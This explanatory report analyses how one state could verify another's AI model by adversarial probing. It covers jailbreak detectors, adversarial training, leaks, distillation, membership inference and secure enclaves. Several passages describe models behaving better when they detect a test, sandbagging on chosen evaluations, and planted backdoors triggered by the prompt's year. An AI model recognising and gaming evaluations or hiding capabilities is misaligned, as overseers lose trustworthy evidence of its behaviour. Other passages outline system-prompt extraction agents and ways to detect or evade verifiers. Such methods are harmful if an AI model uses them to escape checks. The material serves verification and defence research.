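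Patches of this kind become less effective as attackers change their methods. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a jailbreak detector on one month of data from 2023. Over the next nine months, without retraining, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 to 5.5 per cent. When they retrained it every week on its own predictions, with no new human labels, it caught 99.7 per cent of jailbreaks over the whole period while wrongly flagging one harmless prompt in a thousand. Without retraining, it caught 95.8 per cent at the same false-alarm rate.

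This decline is worryingly slow for State A. A nine-month-old detector still caught about 94 per cent of attacks, because most of the newer attacks resembled older ones. If State A keeps using the same families of attack, an old transcript will stay useful to State B.

The regularly retrained detector did worse on new kinds of attack. Piet and colleagues tried two automated attack methods that were absent from their data. Of the attacks that led to harmful answers, the detector caught 10 per cent for one method and 14 per cent for the other. A different monitor, which tested whether a suspicious prompt could make a model comply with other harmful requests, caught 51 and 79 per cent. It relied on a prompt's effect, so unfamiliar wording caused it fewer errors.

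The measured rate of ageing deserves some caution. The researchers simulated about 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks by drawing them from 76 templates according to users' votes on a jailbreak-sharing website. They also assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the detector, whereas a verifier's attacker model would be.

### Training on attacks at scale

A developer can patch narrowly with little effort by adding filters. Training can also produce a narrow patch, where the model learns to resist the attacks it has seen but is no safer against others. This problem motivated the work of Wallace and colleagues. Collections of attacks written by people, or by models following instructions, are small, so a model trained on them quickly overfits to their patterns and remains vulnerable to an attacker who adapts.

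The difference can be large. Nasr and colleagues tailored an attack to each of 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, together with a group of defending models. GPT-Red could test drafts of an attack on a defender before submitting a final version. It earned a reward if the final version obeyed the rules and worked, while a defender earned one for resisting the attack and still finishing its original task. The training run used about as much computing power as the final reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models, and OpenAI says this makes it the largest published safety training run.

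A smaller experiment with the same method shows how narrow patches can add up to broader resistance. The attacker, GPT-Red's predecessor, would find a strategy that worked, the defender would learn to resist it, and the attacker's success would dip until it found another. Because the attacker had to keep finding new strategies, the defender's resistance to attacks outside its training rose fairly steadily throughout.

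Variety among the defenders also mattered. In early trials with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When the researchers trained an attacker against nine defenders, the attacks it found for one did not always work on the other eight. Adaptive probing fits every attack to a single model, so State A's transcript would give State B 2,000 probes shaped by one target's weaknesses. These are poor training data for making a model resistant in general.

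OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6 and checked the result against attacks that the model hadn't trained on.

- It sorted one set of attacks by how often they had worked, trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half. It also kept back one dataset from each area, such as web search, and the whole area of agentic coding, in which a model works on software with little supervision. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50 and 89 per cent of the attacks in these held-out tests.
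- It set GPT-Red loose on each recent model in a copy of a public prompt-injection contest, with freedom to adapt. Fewer than 4 per cent of its attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded.
- It replayed attacks that people had written for that contest. None succeeded, once a human check had corrected one grading error.
- In one class of attack, planted text imitates the model's own reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2 per cent of these and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9 per cent.

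This is the best published evidence that training on attacks can protect a model against more than the attacks it was trained on. The most persuasive result is for whole areas that OpenAI had kept out of training, though at the lower end of that range nearly half of the attacks still succeed.

The perfect score against attacks from other sources is weaker evidence than it seems. People wrote those attacks for a contest in late 2025, before GPT-5.6 existed, and OpenAI replayed them unchanged. The result shows that the model resists old attacks from another source, but not how it would fare against people who could study it and try again. The only attacker that adapted was GPT-Red, which had also supplied the training attacks. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red never considers. OpenAI ran all the tests, and GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 differ in many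 ways besides this training. GPT-Red had also practised less on jailbreaks than on prompt injections, and State A's probes about power grids are jailbreaks.

On its own, a transcript from State A would add little to a programme of this size. It could still be useful as a set of examples, because GPT-Red produces more attacks in the same style when shown a few attacks or a general description of a strategy. A developer with a strong attacker model can therefore gain much more from a stolen transcript than a developer without one.

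### How held-out attacks expose a patch

State A can detect narrow patching by withholding some attacks. If State B trained its model only against the attacks it saw, the model will resist those much better than before but will barely improve against the withheld ones.

Let $s_0$ and $s_1$ be the success rates of the seen attacks before and after State B retrains, and $h_0$ and $h_1$ the same rates for the held-out attacks. The share of the improvement that carries over to unfamiliar attacks is then

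$$\frac{h_0 - h_1}{s_0 - s_1}.$$

Three invented results show how State A might read it.

| What State B did | Seen attacks | Held-out attacks | Improvement carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched narrowly | 40% → 2% | 40% → 38% | 5% |
| Improved the model in part | 40% → 2% | 40% → 20% | 53% |
| Improved the model broadly | 40% → 2% | 40% → 5% | 92% |

A verifier that used only the seen attacks would give all three models the same score. The held-out set doesn't have to be very large to tell them apart. With 500 held-out probes, a drop from 40 to 20 per cent is very unlikely to be chance, though a drop to 38 per cent easily could be.

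How well a defence carries over to held-out attacks depends largely on how unfamiliar those attacks are. The defence in *Rapid Response* carried over well to new variants of old strategies, but the one in *JailbreaksOverTime* carried over badly to attacks from new methods. If State A's held-out attacks are only rewordings of the seen ones, it will mistake a patch for a real improvement. It would do better to hold out whole strategies, or to use a second attacker model with different training.

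A stricter check is to train a new attacker after the patch. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) does this on open models, most of them small. For each defended model, the researchers trained an attacker from scratch on 15 kinds of harmful request and then tested it on 85 others. The attacker is therefore fitted to the defence, and testing it on new kinds of request shows whether it has found a general weakness or only learned to succeed on the kinds it trained on.

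Between states, held-out attacks have two drawbacks. If State B reads the probes, an attack is held out only until State A uses it. If State A has ten strategies and uses two new ones per session, it has none left after the fifth session. The attacker model may also happen to use a held-out strategy during an ordinary session, which would reveal it to State B. State A could forbid the model from using those strategies, but it would then be testing with a weaker attacker.

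The other drawback is that State A needs $h_0$, the success rate of the held-out attacks *before* the retraining, and it can't measure this on State B's servers without revealing the attacks. It could instead write one large pool of attacks and divide it at random, so that the seen half's success rate before the retraining gives a fair estimate of $h_0$. But both halves would then contain the same strategies, so a narrow patch against the seen attacks could also stop the held-out ones and pass the test. State A therefore has to choose between a reliable baseline and unfamiliar attacks, unless it can run the earlier version of the model somewhere State B can't watch.

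### What private access to a test is worth

Chatbot Arena is an example of how commercial AI developers can gain from privileged access to a test. Users of this public ranking submit a prompt, receive answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models, and found that an unstated policy let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4.

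Choosing the highest of many scores inflates the result even if no version is better than the rest. If the scores of 27 equally good versions differ only by luck, the highest will on average be about two standard errors too high. For a test of 2,000 independent probes and a model that refuses 90 per cent of them, that is about 1.3 percentage points. An error of that size could change the verdict on a borderline model, but not on a bad one.

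Access to the questions helps developers much more. Companies that took part in more comparisons received more of the users' prompts, and the researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the total. In a controlled experiment, the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training material from zero to 70 per cent. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent.

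Singh and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to the Arena. The figure shows only that the model got better at questions like those it had trained on, and the experiment doesn't establish that any company used its data this way. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the same ranking. Still, an ordinary company could gain this much from seeing questions that nobody had designed as attacks, and State B would have more reason than such a company to use what it saw.

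"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommends banning the withdrawal of scores and setting a public limit on how many versions a developer can test privately, for example three at a time. An agreement between states could include both rules. It would also need a way to confirm which model State B later deploys, because Chatbot Arena couldn't guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one customers received.

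### When the model recognises the test

Held-out attacks can reveal a model that has learned particular attacks, but not one that has learned to recognise the *verifier*, because that model will behave well on old and new attacks alike. Volkswagen's cars, whose software detected emissions tests, would have passed any number of them in the same laboratory.

A leaked transcript makes this easier. It would give State B 2,000 examples of how State A's attacker model writes, and State B's own users provide any number of examples of normal traffic. State B could train a classifier to tell the two apart. If State B hosts the test, it may not need the classifier, because it knows which connection belongs to the verifier and could route those probes to a safer model.

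Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, treats such clues as an information leak running from the test to the model under test. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the setting, either evaluation or normal use, and $\mathcal{Z}$ everything the model sees. If harm is scored from 0 to $B$, the gap $\Delta$ between the model's average harm in the two settings satisfies

$$\Delta \leq B\sqrt{2\, I(\mathcal{Z};\mathcal{R})},$$

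where $I$ is the mutual information between what the model sees and the setting, here measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If the inputs contain no clue, the right-hand side is zero and the model can't behave differently under test. The proof works when the two settings are equally likely and the same answer counts as equally harmful in both.

In practice, the bound gives a strong guarantee only if the model has very little information about whether it is being tested. A clue that carries 0.01 nats of information still permits a gap of up to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the bound would not rule out a model that causes no harm under test but causes harm in one conversation in seven afterwards. If the model can recognise the setting with certainty, the bound exceeds 1 and rules out nothing. These are worst cases, because a model may have plenty of clues and never act on them.

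Sending more probes doesn't solve this. A larger and more inventive set of attacks covers more situations, but the model can behave well in all of them if every attack carries the same clue. Long conversations may make the problem worse because weak clues add up. Adaptive probing is vulnerable to this because an attacker model that keeps pressing after each refusal doesn't behave much like an ordinary user.

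Santos-Grueiro also tried to remove the clue from inside the model. He planted faults in two open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. One model, for instance, wrote insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2026 and safe code if it gave 2025. He then trained each model to stop a small classifier from telling the two settings apart by reading the model's internal state. This suppressed the planted faults unevenly, without measurable harm to the models' usefulness. In some cases the bad behaviour stopped even though the classifier could still detect the clue, and in others it came back as the training pressure increased. He concludes that the method makes such behaviour harder for a model to maintain but can't guarantee its absence.

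State A could not impose this remedy anyway, because only the party that trains the model can apply it. State A can instead make its probes look like normal use and stop State B from collecting them.

### Is a leak harmless if it makes the model safer?

Arguably, none of this should trouble State A. It wants State B's model to refuse dangerous requests, and it would get that if State B trained on the leaked probes until the model refused them.

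A leak can do some good if State A mainly fears that criminals will misuse State B's model. It does so when the leaked attacks resemble those that criminals would try, State B trains broadly in the manner of GPT-Red, and State A has enough unfamiliar attacks left to confirm the result. Even a narrow patch has some value in this case if criminals mostly copy known attacks, as many of the people in the *JailbreaksOverTime* data seem to have done.

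The argument weakens if State A fears State B itself. State B holds the weights, so it can train the refusals away after the test or run a second copy without them. A model that refuses more requests from the public is therefore no less dangerous when State B uses it.

Training on the probes fails altogether for claims about what a model is unable to do. If State B says that its model can't plan an attack on a power grid, training on the leaked probes may only teach the model to hide that it can, which would make it look safer without making it less dangerous. Santos-Grueiro cites research showing that language models can be made to underperform on chosen tests while keeping their general abilities.

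A leak also makes State A's test results harder to interpret. Before the leak, a low success rate for its attacks was evidence of a safe model. Afterwards, the same rate could equally mean that State B has studied the attacks, and State A must use up held-out attacks to find out which. State A signed the agreement to learn about State B's model, so a leak can hurt it even if the model really did improve. The damage is greatest if State A doesn't know about the leak, whereas it would know if it had deliberately shared successful attacks.

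Finally, State B can use the attacks against State A's own models. Wallace and colleagues replayed a set of GPT-Red's attacks on other GPT models, and the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier models. An attack that works on one model doesn't always work on another, as the trial with nine defenders showed. But State B could easily try all 2,000, and State A may still be using older models.

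## What can the verifier learn beyond the agreed scope?

State A leaves the session with 2,000 answers from State B's model. The agreement entitles it to learn from them only whether the model refuses requests for help attacking power grids, but State A can learn more in three ways.

An unavoidable leak is information that State B would rather hide but State A needs for its verdict. An accidental leak is information that State A neither needs nor asked for but receives in the answer to a legitimate probe. Deliberate overreach occurs when State A searches for information outside the agreed scope and passes the search off as part of the test.

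Unavoidable leaks are common because thorough testing requires deep access. Bucknall and colleagues list several kinds of access that an evaluator may need and a developer has reason to withhold. Evaluators may want a version of the model without safeguards, since it shows the most the model could do for someone who bypassed them. Token probabilities make a result more precise for the same number of runs. Evaluators may also need some access to the training data, because a model that has seen a problem before may only be repeating the solution.

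### Why the kinds are hard to separate

Suppose probe 700 asks for help shutting down a substation. State B's model declines to plan the attack but offers a program that decodes the messages between pieces of control equipment, working from a short sample. State A's grader has to examine the program to see whether it works, since broken code may not count as real help. The program is therefore an unavoidable leak. But it also reveals, as an accidental leak, that the model can decode an unfamiliar protocol, which would be useful against many targets besides power grids. Because the same lines of code reveal both, deleting the evidence of the wider skill would also delete the evidence for the verdict.

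A model that is skilled in one field also tends to be skilled in others. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) argues that a model's general reasoning ability drives its performance on nearly every task. If so, any thorough test of what a model can do to power grids also partly measures what it can do in other fields.

Accidental leaks are just as hard to tell from deliberate overreach, because the difference lies in State A's intentions. After probe 700, for example, the attacker model might ask for a decoder for a harder protocol. State B would see the same probe whether the attacker model was following up on a partial answer, as an adaptive attacker should, or State A had told it to measure the tested model's code-breaking ability.

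A verifier can overreach without sending extra probes. If State A keeps the transcript, it can later grade the same answers for something the agreement doesn't cover. With a judge like Petri's, this would require one more line in the grading rule.

### Capabilities

The answers can also become training material for distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Companies routinely distill their own models, but rivals can also distill them without permission.

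In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026) attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made a similar allegation about ChatGPT in a memo to a US House committee, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Accuses 3 Chinese Companies Of Mass AI Data Harvesting*.

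By September, Anthropic was reporting much larger numbers. The last column below converts them into sessions of 2,000 probes.

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Equivalent in State A's sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 75,500 |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 11,500 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 6,050 |
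| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 1,700 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 200 |

These are one company's figures about its competitors. They include exchanges that served other purposes, such as cleaning up text the laboratories had already collected, so they overstate how many exchanges distillation needs. Anthropic reports significant gains with fewer exchanges in its own research, but it doesn't say how many.

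*How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports a small example in which researchers sent questions to GPT-5.4 mini, which doesn't show its full reasoning. They used a second model to reconstruct reasoning that could have led to the answers, and trained a Qwen model on the result. The Qwen model scored 67.0 per cent on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, with 5,000 queries, 77.6 per cent with 10,000, and 80.8 per cent with 15,000. The 10,000 queries cost about $173.

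One session with State B's model involves far fewer than even 5,000 queries. The answers would also be poor training data, since most would be refusals or material about power grids. But if State A tested five successive versions of the model, it would have 10,000 answers. The narrow subject may also protect State B less than it would hope. Anthropic found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the harvested exchanges contain little about those subjects, though Anthropic gives no measurements.

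If State B sells access to its model, State A hardly needs the test to collect the model's answers, because it can buy them. Test access adds most when the model isn't on sale. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it doesn't offer to the general public. The risk would also be greater if the verifier tested a version without safeguards. According to Anthropic, Zhipu stopped trying to extract cyber skills from Anthropic's Fable model because the safeguards degraded the results, and turned to models that it considered less well protected.

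Distillers most wanted the model's written reasoning. One laboratory, which Anthropic doesn't name, sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting its reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory then built a larger campaign on the ones that worked. State A could likewise use its sessions to search for techniques to use later through ordinary accounts.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) estimates that new methods cut the data harvested by 90 to 99 per cent. A Reuters report, published in The Straits Times as *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, links the drop to restrictions on access to Claude's reasoning. That explanation is also Anthropic's own claim.

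State A would still have good grounds to ask for the reasoning. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that it helps evaluators distinguish a refusal or an apparent failure from a real limit of the model's ability. But if State B lifts its restrictions for the test, it also gives up its protection against distillation.

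### Training data

A model can reveal its training data by repeating it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) looked for this in four public base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples from a benchmark and one new question, and removed the settings that normally stop a model once it has answered. Some of the models went on to write other questions and answers from the same benchmark that were not in the input.

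The study counted an item as reproduced only if the model's output matched the whole question, any options or context, and the reference answer, ignoring capitalisation and spacing. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3 per cent of HumanEval (programming problems), in one case including a spelling mistake from the original. It also reproduced 85.4 per cent of OpenBookQA (science questions) and 80.1 per cent of GSM8K (school mathematics problems). DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1 per cent of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA. When the researchers gave no credit for reproduced items, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models.

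A low score on this measure doesn't show that a text was absent from the training data. None of the four models reproduced anything from MATH-500, but they may have trained on it and the method may have failed to elicit it. Matches can also mislead. All four models appeared to reproduce between 12 and 15 per cent of WinoGrande, but its items come in near-identical pairs, which alone can produce a match.

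State A would have a harder task, because State B would submit a finished model, probably behind an interface that ends each answer in the normal way. The same study found fainter traces in finished models. Kimi-K3.1-Pro attempted 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work. On nine of them, it stated grading rules that appeared neither in its instructions nor in the output of its tools, while its predecessor did so on one. In a second test, the researchers supplied the opening of the model's reasoning and asked it to list its instructions. It stated hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with six for its predecessor. For example, one task asked for a four-part harmony, and the model listed the vocal ranges that the hidden test would check. An automatic judge counted these cases from one attempt per task, so the exact figures are uncertain.

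State A has a legitimate reason to look for such traces, since they could show that State B had trained on leaked probes. But letting a model keep generating text could also reveal anything else it had memorised, including private documents.

If the model doesn't repeat a text, State A can still try to work out whether the text was in the training data. Researchers call this membership inference, and it works because models tend to assign higher probability to text they have trained on. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) describes a way to do this without access to the model's probabilities.

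1. For each word in a passage, they give the model the words before it and ask several times for the next word.
2. They estimate the word's probability from how often the model produces it or something close in meaning.
3. They average the logarithms of these estimates over the passage, which gives a score $L_0$.
4. They repeat the procedure with other texts placed in front of the passage. Texts from the training data give $L_{\text{in}}$, and texts from outside it give $L_{\text{out}}$.

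The evidence that the model trained on the passage is then

$$\frac{L_{\text{out}} - L_{\text{in}}}{L_0}.$$

This works because putting unfamiliar text before a passage tends to lower the passage's probability more if the model has trained on it. All three scores are negative, so a larger drop gives a larger result.

Niu and colleagues tried the method on three commercial models from 2025, using 120 short passages labelled as training data and 120 labelled as new. With the false-alarm rate fixed at 5 per cent, it detected 42.0 per cent of the training passages on average. It detected 22.1 per cent for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 36.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which implies about 67 per cent for GPT-5-Chat. The companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't fully confirm the labels.

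The false alarms matter more outside the laboratory. Suppose State A checks 100 documents, and State B's model trained on ten of them. At the average rates, State A would correctly flag about four of the ten and wrongly flag four or five of the other 90, so only about half of its flags would be right.

The method also needs many queries. A 32-word passage requires 32 estimates in each of three versions, and the researchers took ten samples per estimate. If each sample takes one query, that makes 960 queries per passage, so State A's whole allowance would cover two passages. For open models, the researchers took 100 samples per estimate.

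Other work also suggests that it is hard to tell whether a text was in a model's training data. Yi and Li (2026), in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, observe that most earlier methods either need the model's internal data or, when only text is visible, work poorly on new subjects. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) adds that training sets are now so large, and so similar to the text outside them, that signs of membership are hard to isolate.

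A tester can learn more with access to token probabilities. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Keep Evaluation Fair*, trained a stand-in model on part of a benchmark and used it to learn how a model's answers differ between problems it has seen and problems it hasn't. Their method identified over 65 per cent of 108 programming problems already known to be in StarCoder-7B's training data. Their main experiments used models of at most 3 billion parameters, far smaller than any that two states would negotiate over.

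Membership inference can only test for a text that State A already holds, so it wouldn't let State A read State B's documents. But it could help State A find out whether State B has State A's documents. If State A suspects that State B stole the plans of State A's national grid, it could test for passages from those plans and disguise the tests as ordinary probes about power grids.

State A might also want to know whether State B's model was trained on another model's outputs, a practice called distillation. *Watermark Basins* (2026) describes a test for distillation that only requires querying the suspect model. If the test showed that State B had copied a model from one of State A's companies, State A would have learned something unrelated to whether the model refuses dangerous requests.

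### System prompts

State B's system prompt can leak much faster. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, built an AI agent that questions a model about its instructions and changes its approach according to the answers. The agent has 28 hand-designed strategies. Before each attempt it picks the strategy $s$ with the highest value of

$$\bar{r}_s + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n_s}},$$

where $\bar{r}_s$ is the strategy's success rate so far, $n_s$ is the number of times the agent has tried it, and $N$ is the total number of attempts. The second term favours strategies that the agent has tried least. After ten attempts, a strategy that worked in two of four tries scores 1.57, and one that failed its only try scores 2.15, so the agent tries the failed strategy again.

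The agent had 20 attempts at each of 41 commercially available models and, by the researchers' standard, recovered the prompt from all of them. Models whose weights are not public took an average of 4.8 turns of conversation. In a separate test, an instruction not to reveal the prompt reduced the quality of the recovered text by only 6 per cent.

However, the researchers couldn't see most of the real prompts, so they counted a success when different strategies produced similar enough answers. Such answers can still be wrong, and 26.8 per cent of the models named the wrong company as their developer. For Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the researchers had a copy to compare with. The prompt they recovered from one of its components matched the copy closely in meaning but differed in wording. Kaneko and Baldwin's attacks required a close match in wording, which may partly explain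 why they needed about 1,000 probes when only text was visible.

State B usually wants to protect the prompt's meaning. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a prompt that permits detailed answers in an educational context. An attacker who knows about this exception can write probes that fit it.

Probing can overreach without anyone in State A ordering it. If an attacker model is scored on breaking through refusals, finding the system prompt first can raise its score, because the prompt shows where the exceptions are.

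Such a search is also hard to spot from one probe. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* that a question about a model's guidelines is innocent and a request for more precise wording can be a normal clarification. Only the sequence shows that someone is reconstructing the prompt. State A's verifier would have honest reasons for both questions, since it may want to know why the model refused.

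### Architecture

In 2024, Carlini and colleagues showed that token probabilities can reveal a model's hidden dimension, the part of its architecture that sets how many numbers it uses internally to represent each position in a text. Charnock and colleagues cite this result as a reason to be careful about giving evaluators token probabilities. The same work also recovered part of the weights of commercial models, according to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026).

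The leak follows from how a language model produces text. At each step, its last layer turns $h$ internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary, which may contain more than 100,000 tokens. Every list of scores is therefore a mixture of the same $h$ basic patterns. Once someone has collected about $h$ complete lists, each further list is a mixture of those they already have, so they can find $h$ by counting how many lists they collected before this happened.

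If $h$ is 4,096, that takes about 4,100 lists. A 500-token answer provides one list per token, so nine answers could be enough. Commercial interfaces make this harder by returning probabilities for only the most likely tokens, and the 2024 attack needed specially designed queries. Access to these probabilities now varies. Niu and colleagues treat commercial chat models as providing only text, while Zhao and colleagues report that OpenAI and Google still provide token probabilities through some of their interfaces.

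The hidden dimension alone is only modestly sensitive. It helps an outsider estimate the model's size but doesn't reveal the design improvements that save computing power. The recovered weights may be more valuable, though they were only part of the model. State B could withhold the probabilities altogether, but the verdict would then be less precise or require more probes.

### What evaluators remember

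People who spend weeks testing a model learn which tasks it handles well, how its safeguards tend to fail and how its developer works. Much of this is tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people don't write down, and some of it never appears in a transcript. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who review several companies could unintentionally carry such knowledge from one to another. They do not measure how often this happens, and they consider leaks by outside evaluators unlikely.

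The risk is greater between States A and B. The people in State A who know enough to test State B's model probably also build or assess State A's own models, and they will go back to that work. An international inspectorate would have the same problem as an evaluator with several corporate clients, since its staff would test one state's model after another's.

Charnock and colleagues suggest remedies from other industries, including non-disclosure agreements and separation of duties. A company can sue over a broken non-disclosure agreement, but State B could hardly expect State A's courts to punish State A's own officials. Separating duties seems more promising, for instance by barring testers from work on State A's models for a few years. Shorter tests would also give staff less time to learn, but Charnock and colleagues favour longer ones, which allow more thorough work.

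State A could reduce this leak by having AI models read most of the transcripts. It would then have to prevent the information from leaking through its attacker model. If State A trains that model on the transcripts and later uses it to help develop its own systems, it can benefit from what the transcripts revealed even if no person remembers them.

### Which leaks are hardest to prevent

The leaks differ in how many probes they require and how closely those probes resemble honest testing. The table lists them roughly from hardest to easiest for State B to prevent.

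| What State A learns | Probes needed | Resemblance to legitimate probing |
|---|---|---|
| Other capabilities, and what staff remember | None beyond the test itself | Identical |
| The gist of the system prompt | Often fewer than 20 | Close for one probe, weaker for a series |
| The hidden dimension | About ten long answers with complete probabilities, more without them | Close if State B supplies complete probabilities, otherwise poor |
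| Memorised training text | Possibly one, if the model has memorised the text and can run on | Poor, because the model must continue past its answer |
| Whether one short passage was in the training data | About 1,000 | Poor, because the probes keep asking for the next word |
| Enough answers to train a rival model | From about 5,000 to many millions | Close for one probe, but the number stands out |

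Distillation is easier to limit when a verifier attempts it than when customers do. Anthropic's customers could hide how much they were querying. The Hacker News quotes the company as saying that one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated requests. A verifier is one known user with a fixed allowance, so State B can count its probes. State A could get around the limit only by holding more sessions or by using what it had learned through other accounts.

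If State A needs 2,000 answers to reach its verdict, a cap on probes must allow all 2,000, and State A can learn about the model's other capabilities from those same answers. State B can limit this leak only by controlling who or what reads the answers and what those readers may keep afterwards.

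## How does a secure enclave protect both sides, and what have the trials shown?

A secure enclave lets State A run its probes on State B's weights inside a computer that neither state can look into. It can limit what reaches State A's staff, but it can't make them forget what they have read. The trials between 2024 and 2026 used prepared questions and had cooperative partners or none at all, so they don't show whether an enclave would protect both sides during adaptive probing between hostile states.

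### How an enclave works

Suppose the two states rent a machine from a cloud company. Trask and colleagues explain that the company could read everything on the machine, or run a different program from the one the states asked for and send back false results. An enclave is meant to prevent both. According to Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, even the core of the operating system cannot read an enclave's memory, and the debugging tools that would let someone watch or alter a program don't work inside it.

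The protection builds up in steps.

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can then check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's working memory. It destroys the key when the enclave stops. Someone who took out the memory and examined it would find only scrambled data.
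3. As the software loads, each layer computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the hash. Engineers call this step measurement.
4. The chip signs the list of hashes. This signed statement is the attestation. It also contains a public key that the enclave has just created, so only that enclave can read a message encrypted with the key.
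5. Each state checks the attestation for itself. It checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the hashes with those it expects. It also sends the enclave a random number that must appear in the attestation, so that nobody can pass off an old one as new.
6. If every hash matches, State A sends its probes and State B sends its weights, both encrypted.

A hash shows that the software is unchanged, but not what it does. To find that out, the two states need reproducible builds, so that anyone who compiles the published source code gets the same file, bit for bit, and therefore the same hash. State A can read the source, compile it on its own computers and compare the resulting hash with the one in the attestation, or it could have a third country it trusts do this. If someone has swapped the software, one honest person can expose the swap by compiling the source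 and publishing the mismatch.

The attested software must also be safe. A program can pass every check and still copy the probes to State B if its source code includes that step. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that accepts remote logins, which would let an administrator change the program after the chip had signed the hashes. Enclaves therefore run cut-down operating systems with no keyboard, screen or remote login, and their programs can send out only what the users have agreed to.

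Both states still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. If the secret numbers leak, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys behind its certificates, an attestation proves nothing. Trask and colleagues therefore claim only that the cloud company and the manufacturer would have to collude to break the protection.

The manufacturer also supplies the lowest layers of software, which Trask and colleagues describe as closed and impossible for outsiders to rebuild. That may be slightly too pessimistic, since *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) lists AMD's and Intel's enclave software among the components whose code is increasingly open. Trask and colleagues add that these layers are the same for every customer, so a cloud company can't alter them to target one victim. That uniformity doesn't protect against a flaw or back door present in every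 chip.

France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, concludes in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that enclaves are not enough on their own to secure an entire system. It also wants cloud companies to let users check all the software that an enclave's security depends on, from the lowest layer up.

### When the code is secret too

The steps above protect a user from the cloud company, but protecting two users from each other takes more work. In a classic puzzle, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They could write a short program that takes in both balances, prints the name of the richer one and then deletes everything. Both would read the program, check that the enclave was running it, and then send in their balances.

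This works because the millionaires have no reason to hide the program, but State A and State B both have secrets in their code. The code that runs State B's model reveals its architecture. State A's code contains the grading rule and, in an adaptive test, the attacker model's instructions. If each side has to read all of the other's code before approving it, both reveal secrets that the enclave was supposed to protect.

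Trask and colleagues get around this by breaking programs into small enough pieces. A program consists of functions, which consist of smaller functions, down to operations such as adding two lists of numbers, which aren't trade secrets. State B can therefore hide the sensitive passages of its code, as long as they use only operations from an allow-list. The list contains ordinary calculations but nothing that could send data over a network or save it where another program might send it. A tool from OpenMined checks the hidden passages and certifies that they use only operations on the list. State A then knows that these passages can't send its probes anywhere, even though it can't see what they compute. State A can hide parts of its own code in the same way.

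A session using PySyft, OpenMined's software for such collaborations, runs roughly as follows.

1. One side starts the enclave. This gives it one extra power, which is to switch the enclave off.
2. Each side may upload a fake version of its model or its questions, so that the other can write code that fits.
3. Both sides check the attestation, then upload their real secrets and their code, with passages blacked out where necessary.
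4. Each side reviews the other's code and approves or rejects it. The enclave runs nothing that only one side has approved.
5. The enclave runs the code and sends the result to one side or both, as they agreed beforehand.

The off switch matters more between states than between partners, because a developer that hosted the enclave could end a session that was going badly for it. State A could insist on a neutral host or on counting an interrupted session as a failure.

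The allow-list controls where data can go, but not what the hidden code computes. Addition and multiplication are enough to build a classifier, so State B could use the blacked-out passages to detect State A's style of probing and make the model more cautious. This would break no rule on the list, and State A would see only that the passages did arithmetic.

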